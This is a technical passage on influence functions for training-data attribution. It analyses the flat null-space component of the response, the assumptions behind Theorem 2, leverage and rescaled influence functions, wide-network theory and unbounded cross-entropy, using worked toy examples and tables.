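The equation for θ is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Setting dr/dt = 0 gives H·r = ∇ℓ_k again, so the influence function for removing an example is +H⁺·∇ℓ_k. (The appendix of Mlodozeniec and colleagues has a minus sign in places, which contradicts their own flow equation.)

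### Curved parts decay and flat parts persist

Suppose that the weights have arrived at a minimum θ*, so that H and ∇ℓ_k no longer change. Take a direction with curvature κ in which ∇ℓ_k has a part of size g, and restart the clock at the time of arrival. For κ > 0, the response in this direction is

r(t) = g/κ + (r(0) − g/κ)·e^(−κt).

When κ > 0, r(t) tends to g/κ, the value the pseudo-inverse gives, and the contribution of r(0), left over from earlier training, decays exponentially. With κ = 1, less than 1% of r(0) is left after five units of time. When κ = 0, dr/dt = g, so if g is also zero, r(t) stays at r(0).

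The flat component of the response is therefore fixed before the weights reach θ*. It can arise during training in two ways. First, the gradient ∇ℓ_k can have a component along a direction that is flat at θ*, even if it has none at θ* itself. Second, the Hessian during training generally differs from the Hessian at θ*, so it can turn a displacement in a curved direction into one in a flat direction.

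Solving the flow equation for r combines these effects in one formula:

r(T) = ∫₀ᵀ J(t,T)·∇ℓ_k(θ(t)) dt.

J(t,T) is the derivative of the weights at time T with respect to the weights at time t. Example k pushes the weights at each time t, and J(t,T) gives the part of that push that remains at the end of the run, time T. Only recent pushes remain in curved directions, while pushes from the whole run remain in flat directions.

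Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed J for a full run, from the initial weights to the final ones. They trained a network of 4,810 parameters on small images of handwritten digits until the loss was near zero. The singular values of J are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small changes to the initial weights. About 3,000 of them were extremely close to one, and their input and output directions nearly coincided, so training left changes along these directions almost unchanged. For one such direction, they retrained with changes to the initial weights ranging in size from 0.001 to 1,000, and each time the final weights moved by almost exactly the size of the change.

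About 750 singular values were below one and around 500 were above one, some by orders of magnitude. Values above one cannot occur on a convex loss with a stable step size, so the amplification comes from negative curvature encountered during training.

The flat component is not necessarily large in these 3,000 directions, because a push can survive only if the gradients produce one. Belrose and Scherlis also found that the weights move little along these directions during training, so the training examples' gradients, averaged over the data, have only small components along them. A single example's gradient could still have a larger component, since different examples can cancel in the average.

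Dataset distillation shows more clearly how flat directions retain the effects of earlier training. It learns a few artificial examples so that a model trained on them does well on a large real dataset. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) learn two artificial points for a dataset whose classes are separated by a wavy line. A model trained from scratch on the final two points finds a simple boundary between them, but a model that keeps training while the points move can fit the whole original dataset. The two points constrain only a few directions in weight space at any moment, so the weights keep the changes that earlier positions of the points made along the other directions.

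### Theorem 2 and its assumptions

Theorem 2 of Mlodozeniec and colleagues extends this argument to SGD with its noise. It concerns runs in which the weights converge to the set of local minima. Under six assumptions, and with probability one, the pair (θₜ, rₜ) then converges to the set of pairs

(θ*, H⁺·∇ℓ_k + r_NS),

where θ* is a local minimum, H and ∇ℓ_k take their values at θ*, and r_NS can be any vector in the null space of H. The theorem puts no limit on the size of r_NS and does not guarantee that r_NS settles. In words, the assumptions are:

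- A1: The Hessian of L and the gradient of ℓ_k are bounded, and neither changes faster than in proportion to the movement of the weights.
- A2: The learning rates have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite one, as with ηₜ = 1/t.
- A3: The weights and the response stay bounded throughout training.
- A4: At every local minimum, ∇ℓ_k lies in the column space of H.
- A5: The nonzero eigenvalues of H at the local minima all exceed some fixed positive number.
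- A6: From anywhere close to the minima, gradient flow converges at a uniform rate, and the remaining distance, integrated over time, is finite.

The proof first shows that, under the flow, the difference between the curved part of r and H⁺·∇ℓ_k shrinks as θ(t) approaches θ*. The rate is set by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, apart from a disturbance that also goes to zero. Because the learning rates decay, SGD then tracks the flow more and more closely over any fixed stretch of time. The proof does not need to control the flat part, because the limiting set allows it to take any value. The flat part does settle under the flow, though, because A6 makes the total of all later contributions to it finite.

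Taken literally, A1 fails even for linear regression, because squared error has an unbounded gradient. This failure is harmless, since A3 keeps the weights in a region where the bounds hold. Rectified linear units are more of a problem, because the Hessian jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A3 fails for a classifier that can separate its training classes perfectly and has no weight decay, because its cross-entropy loss has no minimum and the weights grow without bound.

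If the learning rate stays constant, A2 fails and both the weights and the response keep fluctuating around their limits. If the learning rates shrink too fast, training stops before it converges. Even the allowed schedule ηₜ = 1/t is slow, because a million steps amount to only about 14 units of time.

A5 fails for the model with output ab and target 0. The loss is minimised on the two axes, and its curvature at (a, 0) is a², which approaches zero near the origin. As a approaches zero, the response takes arbitrarily long to settle and the pseudo-inverse grows without bound. A6 fails for the loss ¼y⁴, where gradient flow approaches the minimum like 1/√(2t), so the integral of the remaining distance over time is infinite.

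A4 matters most for flat directions. If ∇ℓ_k has a nonzero component of size g along a flat direction at θ*, the response in that direction follows dr/dt = g and grows without limit. With g = 0.001, it grows by 1 every thousand units of time. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that A4 holds automatically for flat directions that come from a symmetry of both L and ℓ_k, such as the rescaling of a rectified linear unit. It needs a separate justification for flat directions that exist only because there is too little data.

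The theorem also does not cover runs that converge to a saddle, a stationary point where the loss curves downwards in some direction. If the curvature in that direction is −μ, the response grows like e^(μt), which is a factor of about 22,000 for μ = 0.1 and t = 100. Deleting the example may well have a finite effect, with the two runs leaving the saddle on different sides, but a derivative cannot describe it. Gradient flow converges to a saddle only from exceptional starting points, as Arbel and Mairal (2022) note in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*. However, a run that passes close to a saddle still amplifies the response while it is nearby, and if the amplified part lies along a direction that is flat at the end of training, nothing later removes it.

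Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the theorem to mean that the influence function can replace the unrolled response late in training, and they test this claim on the Concrete data. Under the theorem's assumptions, the claim is right for the part of the response along curved directions. The theorem neither supports nor contradicts the claim for the part along flat directions, which has to be determined from the training path.

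### The flat component as an integral over training

Let Φ(θ) be the point where gradient flow on L ends when it starts at θ. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, use this map to study how SGD moves along a surface of minima. They assume that the surface is smooth and that the flat directions at each minimum are exactly those tangent to the surface.

- Everywhere near the surface, ∂Φ(θ)·∇L(θ) = 0, where ∂Φ is the matrix of derivatives of Φ. Moving along the flow doesn't change where the flow ends.
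- At a minimum, ∂Φ is the orthogonal projection onto the flat directions. After a small step up the valley wall the flow returns to where it was, and after a small step along the valley it stays put.

Now train on the weighted loss. The weights follow dθ/dt = −∇L + ε·∇ℓ_k, so by the chain rule

dΦ(θ)/dt = ∂Φ·(−∇L + ε·∇ℓ_k) = ε·∂Φ·∇ℓ_k.

The unweighted part of training drops out completely. Only the pushes from example k can change the destination. Integrating up to time T and differentiating at ε = 0 gives

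∂Φ(θ(T))·r(T) = ∫₀ᵀ ∂Φ(θ(t))·∇ℓ_k(θ(t)) dt.

As T grows, θ(T) approaches θ* and the matrix on the left becomes the projection onto the flat directions. Hence

r_NS = ∫₀^∞ ∂Φ(θ(t))·∇ℓ_k(θ(t)) dt.

Throughout training, example k's gradient shifts the point on the surface of minima that the weights are heading for. The flat component is the integral of these shifts over training. The final weights determine only the integrand's last value, which is zero under A4.

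### An illustration with two weights

This made-up example has two weights, x and y, with

L = ½λx²,  ℓ_k = cx + ex²y.

The training loss does not depend on y, so its minima form the line x = 0. The other examples must contribute terms that cancel those of ℓ_k in the average. Suppose λ = 2, c = e = 1, and training starts at x = 2, y = 0.

During training, x(t) = 2e^(−2t) and y stays at 0. The run ends at (0, 0), where the loss has curvature 2 along x and 0 along y, and ∇ℓ_k = (1, 0). The influence function is therefore (0.5, 0).

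The true response along y obeys dr_y/dt = ex², the slope of ℓ_k along y. This slope falls from 4 at the start of training to zero at the end. Its integral is ex₀²/(2λ), where x₀ is the starting value of x, so here r_y = 1. Φ gives the same answer because it sends (x, y) to (0, y), so ∂Φ keeps the y part of each push and discards the x part.

Starting at x = 4 leads to exactly the same final weights.

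| Start | Final weights | Influence function | Flat component | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 4) | (0.5, 4) |

Running the flow on the weighted loss with ε = 0.01 confirms this. The weights reach about (0.005, 0.010) from x = 2 and about (0.005, 0.040) from x = 4.

At (0, 0) the two runs have the same loss, gradients, Hessian and higher derivatives. Any formula that takes only the final weights and the data must return the same value for both, so it is wrong for at least one of them. To be right for both, the formula would need some information about the path, such as the starting weights. More terms in the Taylor expansion or a better solver would not provide that information.

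Averaging over random seeds doesn't help either. If half of the runs start at x = 2 and half at x = −2, the flat component is 1 in all of them, because it depends on x₀². So the average retrained model moves along y, even though the average influence function has no y component.

### Starting at the minimum, and the order of limits

Arbel and Mairal study this kind of sensitivity for bilevel problems in general, where an outer variable changes the loss that an inner optimisation minimises. For attribution, the outer variable is ε and the inner optimisation is training. When the inner loss has many minima, the solution is ambiguous, so they use a selection map, a rule that picks one stationary point for each value of the outer variable and each starting point. Following gradient flow to its end is one such rule.

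They prove that this selection is differentiable in the outer variable if it ends at a local minimum and the loss meets certain conditions. The main one, the parametric Morse–Bott property, requires the stationary points, taken over all values of the outer variable, to form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of outer variables plus the number of flat directions. Nearby values of ε then give surfaces of minima of the same shape. The derivative is the limit of the flow equation for r, and they note that it may have a component in the null space of the Hessian. The same property implies A4.

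If training starts at the minimum, under the flow equation the weights never move, so ∇ℓ_k never has a flat part. Because r starts at zero, it stays in the column space, so its null-space part is zero and the derivative is exactly H⁺·∇ℓ_k. The pseudo-inverse therefore gives the exact first-order effect of a warm start, which means reducing the weight of example k and continuing from the trained weights until training converges. The derivative for retraining from the original starting weights is different whenever the integral for r_NS is not zero.

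Vicol and colleagues draw the same line between cold-start and warm-start algorithms for bilevel problems, and list influence-function estimation among the applications.

The two-weight illustration breaks the Morse–Bott condition. For ε ≠ 0 its weighted loss has no stationary point, because the slope along y is −εx², which is zero only at x = 0, where the slope along x is −ε. The weighted run settles near x = ε/2 and then drifts along y at a rate of about ε³/4. With ε = 0.01, y takes about 40,000 units of time at that rate to move another 0.01, the amount it moved in early training. If you let t go to infinity before differentiating, y has no limit, but if you differentiate at a fixed t and then let t grow, you get the response in the table. Differentiating first is the relevant order for attribution, since real runs stop. With c = 0, the line of minima survives for every small ε and the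 two orders agree.

A stronger version of this problem appears in Arbel and Mairal's picture of a loss shaped like a Mexican hat, with a circular trough of minima. An arbitrarily small deformation can turn the minimum where training ended into a saddle, so that the flow leaves it and ends far away around the trough. A response computed at finite time is still a correct derivative, but it describes deletion well only if ε is small compared with the inverse of the training time.

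### Noise keeps moving the weights

Gradient flow stops when it reaches a minimum, but SGD with a constant learning rate keeps moving. Li and colleagues show that, for very small learning rates η, the weights then drift slowly along the valley of minima. SGD's noise moves the weights back and forth across the valley, and the valley walls keep this motion small. No force pushes the weights back along the valley. Because the steepness of the walls varies from place to place, the motion across the valley causes an average drift along it of order η² per step. After about 1/η² steps, the weights have drifted a distance that doesn't shrink with η. For η = 0.001, this takes on the order of a million steps.

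The direction of the drift depends on the noise. If each step adds a fresh random error to the target, the weights drift towards minima where the Hessian has a smaller trace. Down-weighting an example changes both the curvature and the noise, so it can change the drift. The integral for r_NS omits this change in drift because it assumes gradient flow, but the recursion with the actual batches includes it. A2 limits the drift, because an effect of order ηₜ² per step has a finite total when the squared learning rates have a finite sum.

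### Models with no flat component

Mlodozeniec and colleagues remark, without a proof, that the flat component is zero throughout training for generalised linear models. These models, which include linear and logistic regression, make their prediction from a weighted sum w·x_i of the inputs. The loss on example i depends on the weights only through this sum, so

∇ℓ_i = ℓ′_i·x_i,  H = (1/N)·Σ ℓ″_i·x_i·x_iᵀ.

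If every ℓ″_i is positive, the flat directions at every point in weight space are the vectors perpendicular to all the inputs x_i. Each push from example k is a multiple of x_k, and multiplying r by I − ηₜ·Hₜ only adds multiples of the inputs. Since r starts at zero, it remains a combination of the inputs at every step, so its flat component is exactly zero.

Suppose a linear regression with two weights has two examples, both with input (1, 2) and with targets 0 and 2. The flat direction is (2, −1). Starting at (0, 0) or at (2, −1) leads to different final weights, but the response to removing the example with target 2 is (−0.2, −0.4) in both cases. The final position along the flat direction therefore depends on the starting point but not on whether that example is included. For the response to have a flat component, the gradients during training must point partly along directions that are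 flat at the end.

Training can move a neural network's weights along flat directions because ∇f_i depends on the weights. The column space of the Hessian changes as the weights move, so an update that lay in it early in training may lie partly outside it by the end.

Some flat directions contribute nothing even in a nonlinear model. The model with output ab is an example. Every loss that depends only on ab has a gradient proportional to (b, a), and gradient flow on such a loss keeps a² − b² constant. Down-weighting an example cannot change this constant, so the response satisfies

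a·r_a − b·r_b = 0.

The flat direction at a minimum is (a, −b), so by the equation r has no component along it. In this model, the pseudo-inverse gives the true response to retraining from any starting point whose flow reaches the curve of minima. If you rewrite the model as 4αb, the flow keeps α² − b² constant instead, and the true response changes to match the pseudo-inverse in the new coordinates.

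The same reasoning applies to each hidden rectified linear unit in a network without weight decay. Gradient flow conserves the squared length of the unit's incoming weights, including the bias, minus that of its outgoing weights, so the response has no component along the corresponding rescaling direction. With finite steps, this holds only approximately. In the ab model, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²s², where s is the residual. Rescaling symmetries may account for many of a network's flat directions, but under gradient flow the flat component of the response must lie along other flat directions, mainly those that the data leave undetermined.

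### Slightly curved directions in a finite run

So far "flat" has meant zero curvature, but a real run can't tell zero from very small. Suppose that the weights stay near θ* for a time t, and that r starts at zero. Along a direction with curvature λ, the response is g times the factor

(1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

When λt is large, this factor is close to 1/λ, as in the influence function. When λt is small, it is close to t, the value for a direction with no curvature. With λ = 0.001 and t = 100, the factor is 95, compared with 1,000 for the influence function. The table compares it with the factors from the pseudo-inverse and from damping of 1/t = 0.01.

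| Curvature | Pseudo-inverse | Training for t = 100 | Damping 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 95 | 91 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Damping comes out close to stopping after a finite time. Vicol and colleagues describe the same relationship for separate steps. Differentiating through K gradient steps of size α that start at the minimum gives the first K terms of the series that LiSSA uses,

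α·Σ (I − αH)ʲ,  j = 0, …, K − 1,

with α = 1/σ. The result therefore has the same built-in damping as LiSSA's. In the table's terms t = αK, so K = 1,000 steps of size 0.1 again give 95 for a curvature of 0.001.

This supports damping only for the warm-start question, since the calculation assumes that r is zero when the weights reach θ*. In a full run, r has already accumulated a value by then, and most of it persists along weakly curved directions. For λt = 0.1, 90% of it is still there at the end. Damping reproduces the slow approach to 1/λ but omits this remainder.

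In the Concrete runs, the effective step size is 0.3 and training lasts 580 steps, with a warm-up over the first 58. The total training time is therefore about 165, if the learning rate is constant after the warm-up and gradient clipping rarely takes effect. Directions with a curvature well below 1/165, or 0.006, are effectively flat. Weight decay removes less than 0.2% of the movement accumulated along a flat direction. In the network that Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the weight decay is 10⁻³ and the training time is about 456, so a flat direction retains 63% of the earliest pushes and more of the later ones.

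The pseudo-inverse used for the exact Hessian inverts every eigenvalue larger than 10⁻⁴ times the largest one. If the largest were 10, this would include directions with curvatures down to 0.001. Along a direction with that curvature, the response would move only 15% of the way to the value the formula gives after 165 units of time at the minimum.

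## What happens when the network fits every example exactly?

A network with enough weights can often interpolate its training data, meaning its output equals the target on every training example. For the loss ½(f − y)², the gradient ∇ℓ_k is the residual times ∇f_k, so at such a minimum it is zero for every k. The influence function H⁺·∇ℓ_k is then also zero for every example, as is the damped version (H + λI)⁻¹·∇ℓ_k. Taken literally, the formula implies that removing any single example would have no first-order effect on any query.

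Theorem 2 of Mlodozeniec and colleagues can still apply. Its assumption A4 holds automatically because the zero vector lies in every column space. Since r_IF is zero, the response consists entirely of the flat component that accumulated during training. The residuals are also zero, so H equals G, and moving along a flat direction changes no training output to first order. This includes the output on example k, which training still fits exactly even when k has less weight. The response can therefore change only the outputs on inputs outside the training set.

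Suppose that a model with weights x and y outputs x on a first example and x(1 + y) on a second, both with target 0. Every point with x = 0 fits both examples, so y is the flat direction. Gradient flow from (1, 0) ends at about (0, −0.247). Both examples' gradients are zero there, so the influence function predicts that deleting the second example leaves y unchanged. But only the second example changes y during training, so without it y would have stayed at 0, which is a rise of 0.247. Differentiating through the training run predicts a rise of 0.136.

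So the flat component accounts for just over half of the change. The other 0.111 arises because deleting an example is too large a step for a derivative to describe accurately, even though 0.136 is the exact derivative.

(Real training stops with small residuals, so influence scores are tiny but not zero. If two examples differ only in their residuals, their scores are in proportion to the error that training has not yet removed. The ranking then partly reflects how slowly training fitted each example.)

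### Deleting an example can delete its curvature

A linear model shows this second error without any flat component. Let the weights be a and b, both starting at zero. Example A has input (1, 0) and example B has input (0, 1), so the output is a on A and b on B. Both targets are 1. To keep the numbers simple, add the two losses instead of averaging them, and give B a weight w:

½(a − 1)² + (w/2)(b − 1)².

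The weight w scales example B's contribution to the training loss, from full weight at w = 1 to deletion at w = 0. For any positive w, training converges to (1, 1). At w = 0, b receives no gradient and stays at 0, so training converges to (1, 0). The derivative of the final b with respect to w is therefore zero at w = 1, yet deleting B changes b by −1.

With both examples present, the Hessian is the identity matrix, so the loss is strictly convex and has no flat directions. The implicit function theorem therefore applies, and zero is the correct derivative. Only B gives the loss curvature in the b direction, so removing B makes that direction flat.

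Unrolled differentiation fails here too. After training for time t, b equals 1 − e^(−wt), a smooth function of w. Its derivative at w = 1 is t·e^(−t). At t = 10, unrolled differentiation therefore predicts that deleting B changes b by −0.00045, but the actual change is −0.99995.

The effect of removing B also depends on where retraining starts. If training continues from (1, 1) without B, the weights don't change, because they already fit A. The influence function's estimate of zero is exactly right for this warm start, but wrong for retraining from the original starting weights.

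A small penalty removes the discontinuity but barely improves the prediction. With (μ/2)(a² + b²) added to the loss and μ = 0.01, the minimum is at b = w/(w + μ), whose slope at w = 1 is μ/(1 + μ)², or 0.0098.

| Weight of B | Final b | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.981 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.980 |

The linear formula predicts that deletion changes b by −0.0098, but the actual change is −0.990, so the formula underestimates the effect by a factor of (1 + μ)/μ, which is 101. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) illustrates influence functions as a straight line from the minimum at full weight to a prediction at zero weight. Here the line is accurate at half weight, but more than nine-tenths of the fall in b happens after w drops below 0.1.

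The relevant quantity is example k's leverage, its share of the curvature in the direction of its own input:

h_k = ℓ″_k·x_kᵀH⁻¹x_k,

where H is the Hessian of the summed loss. Without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of curved directions, and none of them can exceed 1. A regression with 10 weights and 1,000 examples has an average leverage of at most 0.01, which is why the error is usually negligible in classical statistics. If there are at least as many weights as examples and the inputs are linearly independent, N examples share N curved directions and every leverage is exactly 1. Each example is then the only source of curvature in some direction. The same holds for a network's Gauss-Newton matrix when its N output gradients are linearly independent.

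### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, subtract the example's curvature before inverting the Hessian. With H_k as example k's contribution to H, their estimate of the change in the weights is

RIF_k = (H − H_k)⁻¹·∇ℓ_k.

This estimate is one step of Newton's method on the loss without example k, starting from the trained weights. The estimate for a group of examples is the sum of the individual estimates.

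The correction needs no second inversion in a generalised linear model. There H_k is ℓ″_k·x_k·x_kᵀ, a matrix of rank one, and the Sherman–Morrison formula for updating an inverse gives

RIF_k = H⁻¹·∇ℓ_k / (1 − h_k).

For example B, h is 1/1.01, so the factor 1/(1 − h) is 101. Multiplying the estimate of −0.0098 by this factor gives −0.990, which is exactly right. Newton's method reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step, so the rescaled estimate is exact whenever a single example is removed from a linear regression and the remaining Hessian is invertible. Rescaling also corrects the estimate for the one-weight model w·x at the start of this reference, where the influence function predicted −0.40 for removing (2, 6) and retraining gave −0.67. That example contributes 4 of the 10 units of summed curvature, so h is 0.4 and the rescaled estimate is −0.40/(1 − 0.4) = −0.67.

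At μ = 0 the rescaled estimate is undefined, because h is 1 and the formula multiplies zero by infinity. As μ shrinks towards zero, the estimate tends to −1, which is correct if training starts from zero. If b had started at 0.5, deleting B would have left b at 0.5, a change of −0.5, but the estimate would still tend to −1. The rescaling accounts for the lost curvature but not for the starting weights or the training path, so it can't recover a flat component either.

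Adding up estimates also goes wrong when examples resemble each other. If the data contain two copies of B, with μ = 0.01 as before, each copy has a leverage of about one half. Deleting one copy changes b by only −0.0049, which matches its rescaled estimate. Deleting both changes b by −0.995, but the two rescaled estimates add up to −0.0099, again an underestimate by a factor of 101. The plain influence-function estimates, added together, underestimate the change by a factor of 201. A Newton step that removes both copies from the Hessian at once would be exact, but it needs a new inversion for every group.

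The main theorem of Rubinstein and Hopkins excludes such cases. It bounds the gap between the summed estimates and the Newton step for the whole group, provided that different examples contribute curvature in nearly perpendicular directions. For linear regression on n random Gaussian inputs with d features, where n is larger than d by a constant factor, they argue informally that the bound covers groups of up to about n/√d examples. An earlier bound for plain influence functions covers about n/d². With n = 10,000 and d = 2,500, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 200 examples against far less than one. These figures are guarantees, and a method can do better than its guarantee. The regression also has more examples than weights. Without regularisation, the theorem's constants grow without bound as d approaches n, so the theorem applies to a model that interpolates only if the model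 is regularised.

### How well the rescaling works on real data

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on logistic regression with a mild L2 penalty. They converted images, sounds and emails into fixed features, mostly using pretrained networks, and trained only the classifier. Their main comparison uses five two-class problems.

| Task | Features | Training examples | Features per example | Test accuracy |
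|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial or natural sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 | 83.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | 80.9% |
| Trucks or automobiles | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | 92.7% |
| Dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 | 98.3% |
| Spam or legitimate email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 | 96.1% |

For each task and each way of choosing a group, they removed 40 groups, ranging in size from 0.1% to 5% of the training data. Some groups were random, some were clusters of similar examples, and some came from the examples with the largest influence scores. After each removal they retrained to a strict convergence criterion, then compared the predicted and actual changes in test predictions, test loss and loss on the original training set. They present the results as scatter plots, without a table of errors. In nearly every plot the rescaled predictions lie close to the line of perfect agreement,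 and the plain influence function typically underestimates the change.

Two further experiments support the leverage explanation. On film reviews with 512 features, the two methods agreed when there were far more reviews than features, and the influence function became less accurate as Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the number of reviews. On the dog and fish images, the influence function was accurate only under strong regularisation.

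If all examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every score by about the same factor. The influence function then ranks the examples correctly but misjudges the size of their effects, which may be why earlier studies found high correlations alongside systematic underestimation. In the cat and dog data, however, the factor differed so much between groups chosen in different ways that a group with a larger predicted effect sometimes had a smaller actual one. Leverage also matters for finding poisoned data. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the truck and automobile data, the influence function tended to underestimate how much the copy changed the model's output on that image, while the rescaled version came much closer.

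The rescaled predictions were visibly less accurate for the sounds and for the smallest samples of film reviews. Only the dog and fish task has more features than examples, and every model has a convex loss with a penalty, so the starting weights don't matter once training has converged. The experiments therefore show that lost curvature is a large source of error in high dimensions. They can't show how large it is compared with the flat component in a neural network, because these models have no flat component.

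### An earlier analysis of wide networks

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, had already derived the leverage factor for neural networks. They wanted to explain why experiments had found influence functions inaccurate under weak regularisation. Their network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units and an output layer with fixed weights. They train the hidden weights W on squared error plus the penalty (λ/2)·‖W − W(0)‖², where W(0) is the starting value of W.

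As the width of such a network grows, each weight moves less during training, and the gradients ∇f_i barely change. The network then behaves like a linear model whose inputs are those gradients. Its predictions match those of kernel ridge regression, a penalised regression that uses the data only through a matrix K of inner products between examples. Here K is the neural tangent kernel, which contains the inner products between gradients. Kernel ridge regression has an exact formula for the effect of leaving out one example, so Zhang and Zhang could compare the classical influence function's estimate with the true effect.

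The comparison depends on two residuals. To leading order, the true effect of example k on a query is proportional to the residual on k of a model trained without k. The influence function uses the residual of a model trained with k, which is smaller by the factor 1 − h_k. It therefore misses a share h_k of the effect. They prove that this share is at least

λ_min/(λ_min + λ),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K. (The full bound on the error also subtracts a second-order term, which they expect to be small.) As λ goes to zero the bound goes to 1, and the influence function misses the whole effect. For examples A and B, K is the identity, so with λ = 0.01 the bound is 1/1.01. The formula misses 99% of the effect, which is the factor of 101 again.

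The experiments used pairs of classes, sevens against nines from MNIST and cars against planes from CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images each. For λ between 1/16 and 16, the average error of the influence function followed the bound closely. The error was also smaller for images in dense regions of the data, as the example with two copies of B suggests, because similar examples share their curvature.

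Zhang and Zhang also compared the predictions of the exact kernel formula, rather than the classical one, with the effects measured by retraining. At a width of 10,000 units, the correlation was 0.977 on MNIST and 0.968 on CIFAR-10. At 80,000 units, both correlations were about 0.996. Over the same increase in width, the rank correlation rose from 0.934 to 0.973 on MNIST and from 0.858 to 0.961 on CIFAR-10. Their proof that the network matches the kernel requires a width that grows at least as the eighth power of the number of examples. For 5,000 images that is about 4 × 10²⁹ units, ignoring constant factors, so the networks in these experiments were far too narrow for the proof to apply. The required width also grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so the proof does not cover exact interpolation.

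Rubinstein and Hopkins later found the same dependence on regularisation in their dog and fish experiment, but that experiment used logistic regression and does not test the theory for wide networks. The theory can't account for the flat component because it assumes fixed gradients, which make a network linear in its weights. In networks of ordinary width, the gradients change during training, so both errors can occur together, as they did in the model with outputs x and x(1 + y).

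### Cross-entropy has no minimum to reach

Everything so far assumes that the loss has a minimum. *Under the Influence* (2026) explicitly assumes, in deriving the classical formula, that the trained weights are a global minimum of the training loss. If a classifier separates its training classes perfectly and is trained on cross-entropy without weight decay, the loss has no minimum, so Theorem 2 does not cover this case.

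*Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) gives a short argument that if some weights θ of a linear model classify every training example correctly, the loss can get as close to zero as you like but never reach it. With labels y of ±1 and output f, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−y·f)), which is always positive. Multiplying θ by a growing number t makes every y·f grow, so the loss tends to zero. The argument also applies to a neural network that classifies every training example correctly, because scaling up its final layer has the same effect.

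Examples A and B show how this affects attribution. If both have the label +1 and we train the same two weights from zero on the summed logistic loss, the weight b follows db/dt = 1/(1 + e^b) and grows without bound, roughly like log t. Without B, it would stay at 0. The table compares three answers for how much b changes when B is deleted.

| Training time | Influence formula | Unrolled differentiation | Actual change |
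|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.11 | −1.02 | −2.18 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −6.90 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −13.82 |

The formula and the derivative agree increasingly well, but the actual change grows without limit, so b has no final value whose derivative could be −1. The −1 is also sensitive to damping because it is the ratio of a gradient to a curvature, both about 10⁻⁶ at the latest time in the table. Damping of 0.001 would shrink it to −0.001.

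The direction of the weights does converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that in logistic regression the direction tends to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that for separable classification the limiting direction is the meaningful object, since there is no finite minimiser. But this direction still jumps when B's weight reaches zero. For any positive weight w, b lags behind a by about log(1/w), a gap that becomes negligible relative to a and b as both grow, so the direction tends to (1, 1)/√2, whereas without B it is (1, 0). The limit also depends on the optimiser, and the 2017 paper notes that adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different one.

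Weight decay restores a finite minimum. With μ = 0.01, b is 3.36 at the minimum, and deleting B returns it to 0. The influence function predicts a change of −0.79, and the rescaled version predicts −3.36. The rescaled estimate is exact in this case because, after B is deleted, the quadratic penalty is the only part of the loss that depends on b.

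## When does the missing part change an attribution?

To first order, removing example k changes a measurement by (1/N)·∇m·r. The influence function gives only the curved part of r, so for a run that has converged its error is

(1/N)·∇m·r_NS.

The error is large only if the flat component is long and the measurement's gradient also points along it.

In the earlier two-weight illustration, the training loss depends on x but not on y. The influence function is (0.5, 0). The true response is (0.5, 1) if training starts at x = 2 and (0.5, 4) if it starts at x = 4. The table gives ∇m·r for three measurements, before division by N.

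| ∇m | Influence function | True value, start at x = 2 | True value, start at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| (1, −1) | 0.50 | −0.50 | −3.50 |

The first measurement barely depends on y, and the estimate is within 8% of the true value for both runs. For the second measurement, the estimate is a third of the true value in one run and a ninth in the other. For the third measurement, the estimate has the wrong sign, so a developer would conclude that the example lowered the measurement when it had raised it.

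An influence estimate can also be free of error when the measurement depends entirely on flat directions, provided r_NS is zero. In the linear regression with two examples at input (1, 2), the gradient for a query at (2, −1) lies entirely in the flat direction. The model's prediction there is arbitrary because it depends on the starting weights. But the response to removing the example with target 2 was (−0.2, −0.4), whose inner product with (2, −1) is zero, so the influence function correctly predicts no effect.

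Two long vectors can have a small inner product. In the 3,771 or more flat dimensions of the smallest Concrete network, two random vectors of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.016. But the flat component and the query gradient aren't random. If the query resembles example k, their gradients probably point in similar directions for much of training, which would make the error largest for the examples most like the query.

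### Symmetries of the architecture

Some flat directions come from the architecture rather than the data. For instance, scaling a rectified linear unit's incoming and outgoing weights by reciprocal positive factors leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. If v is the direction in which the weights begin to move under this rescaling, then ∇m·v = 0 for every measurement m that depends only on the network's output. The response's component along v therefore adds nothing to the error, whatever the optimiser or step size.

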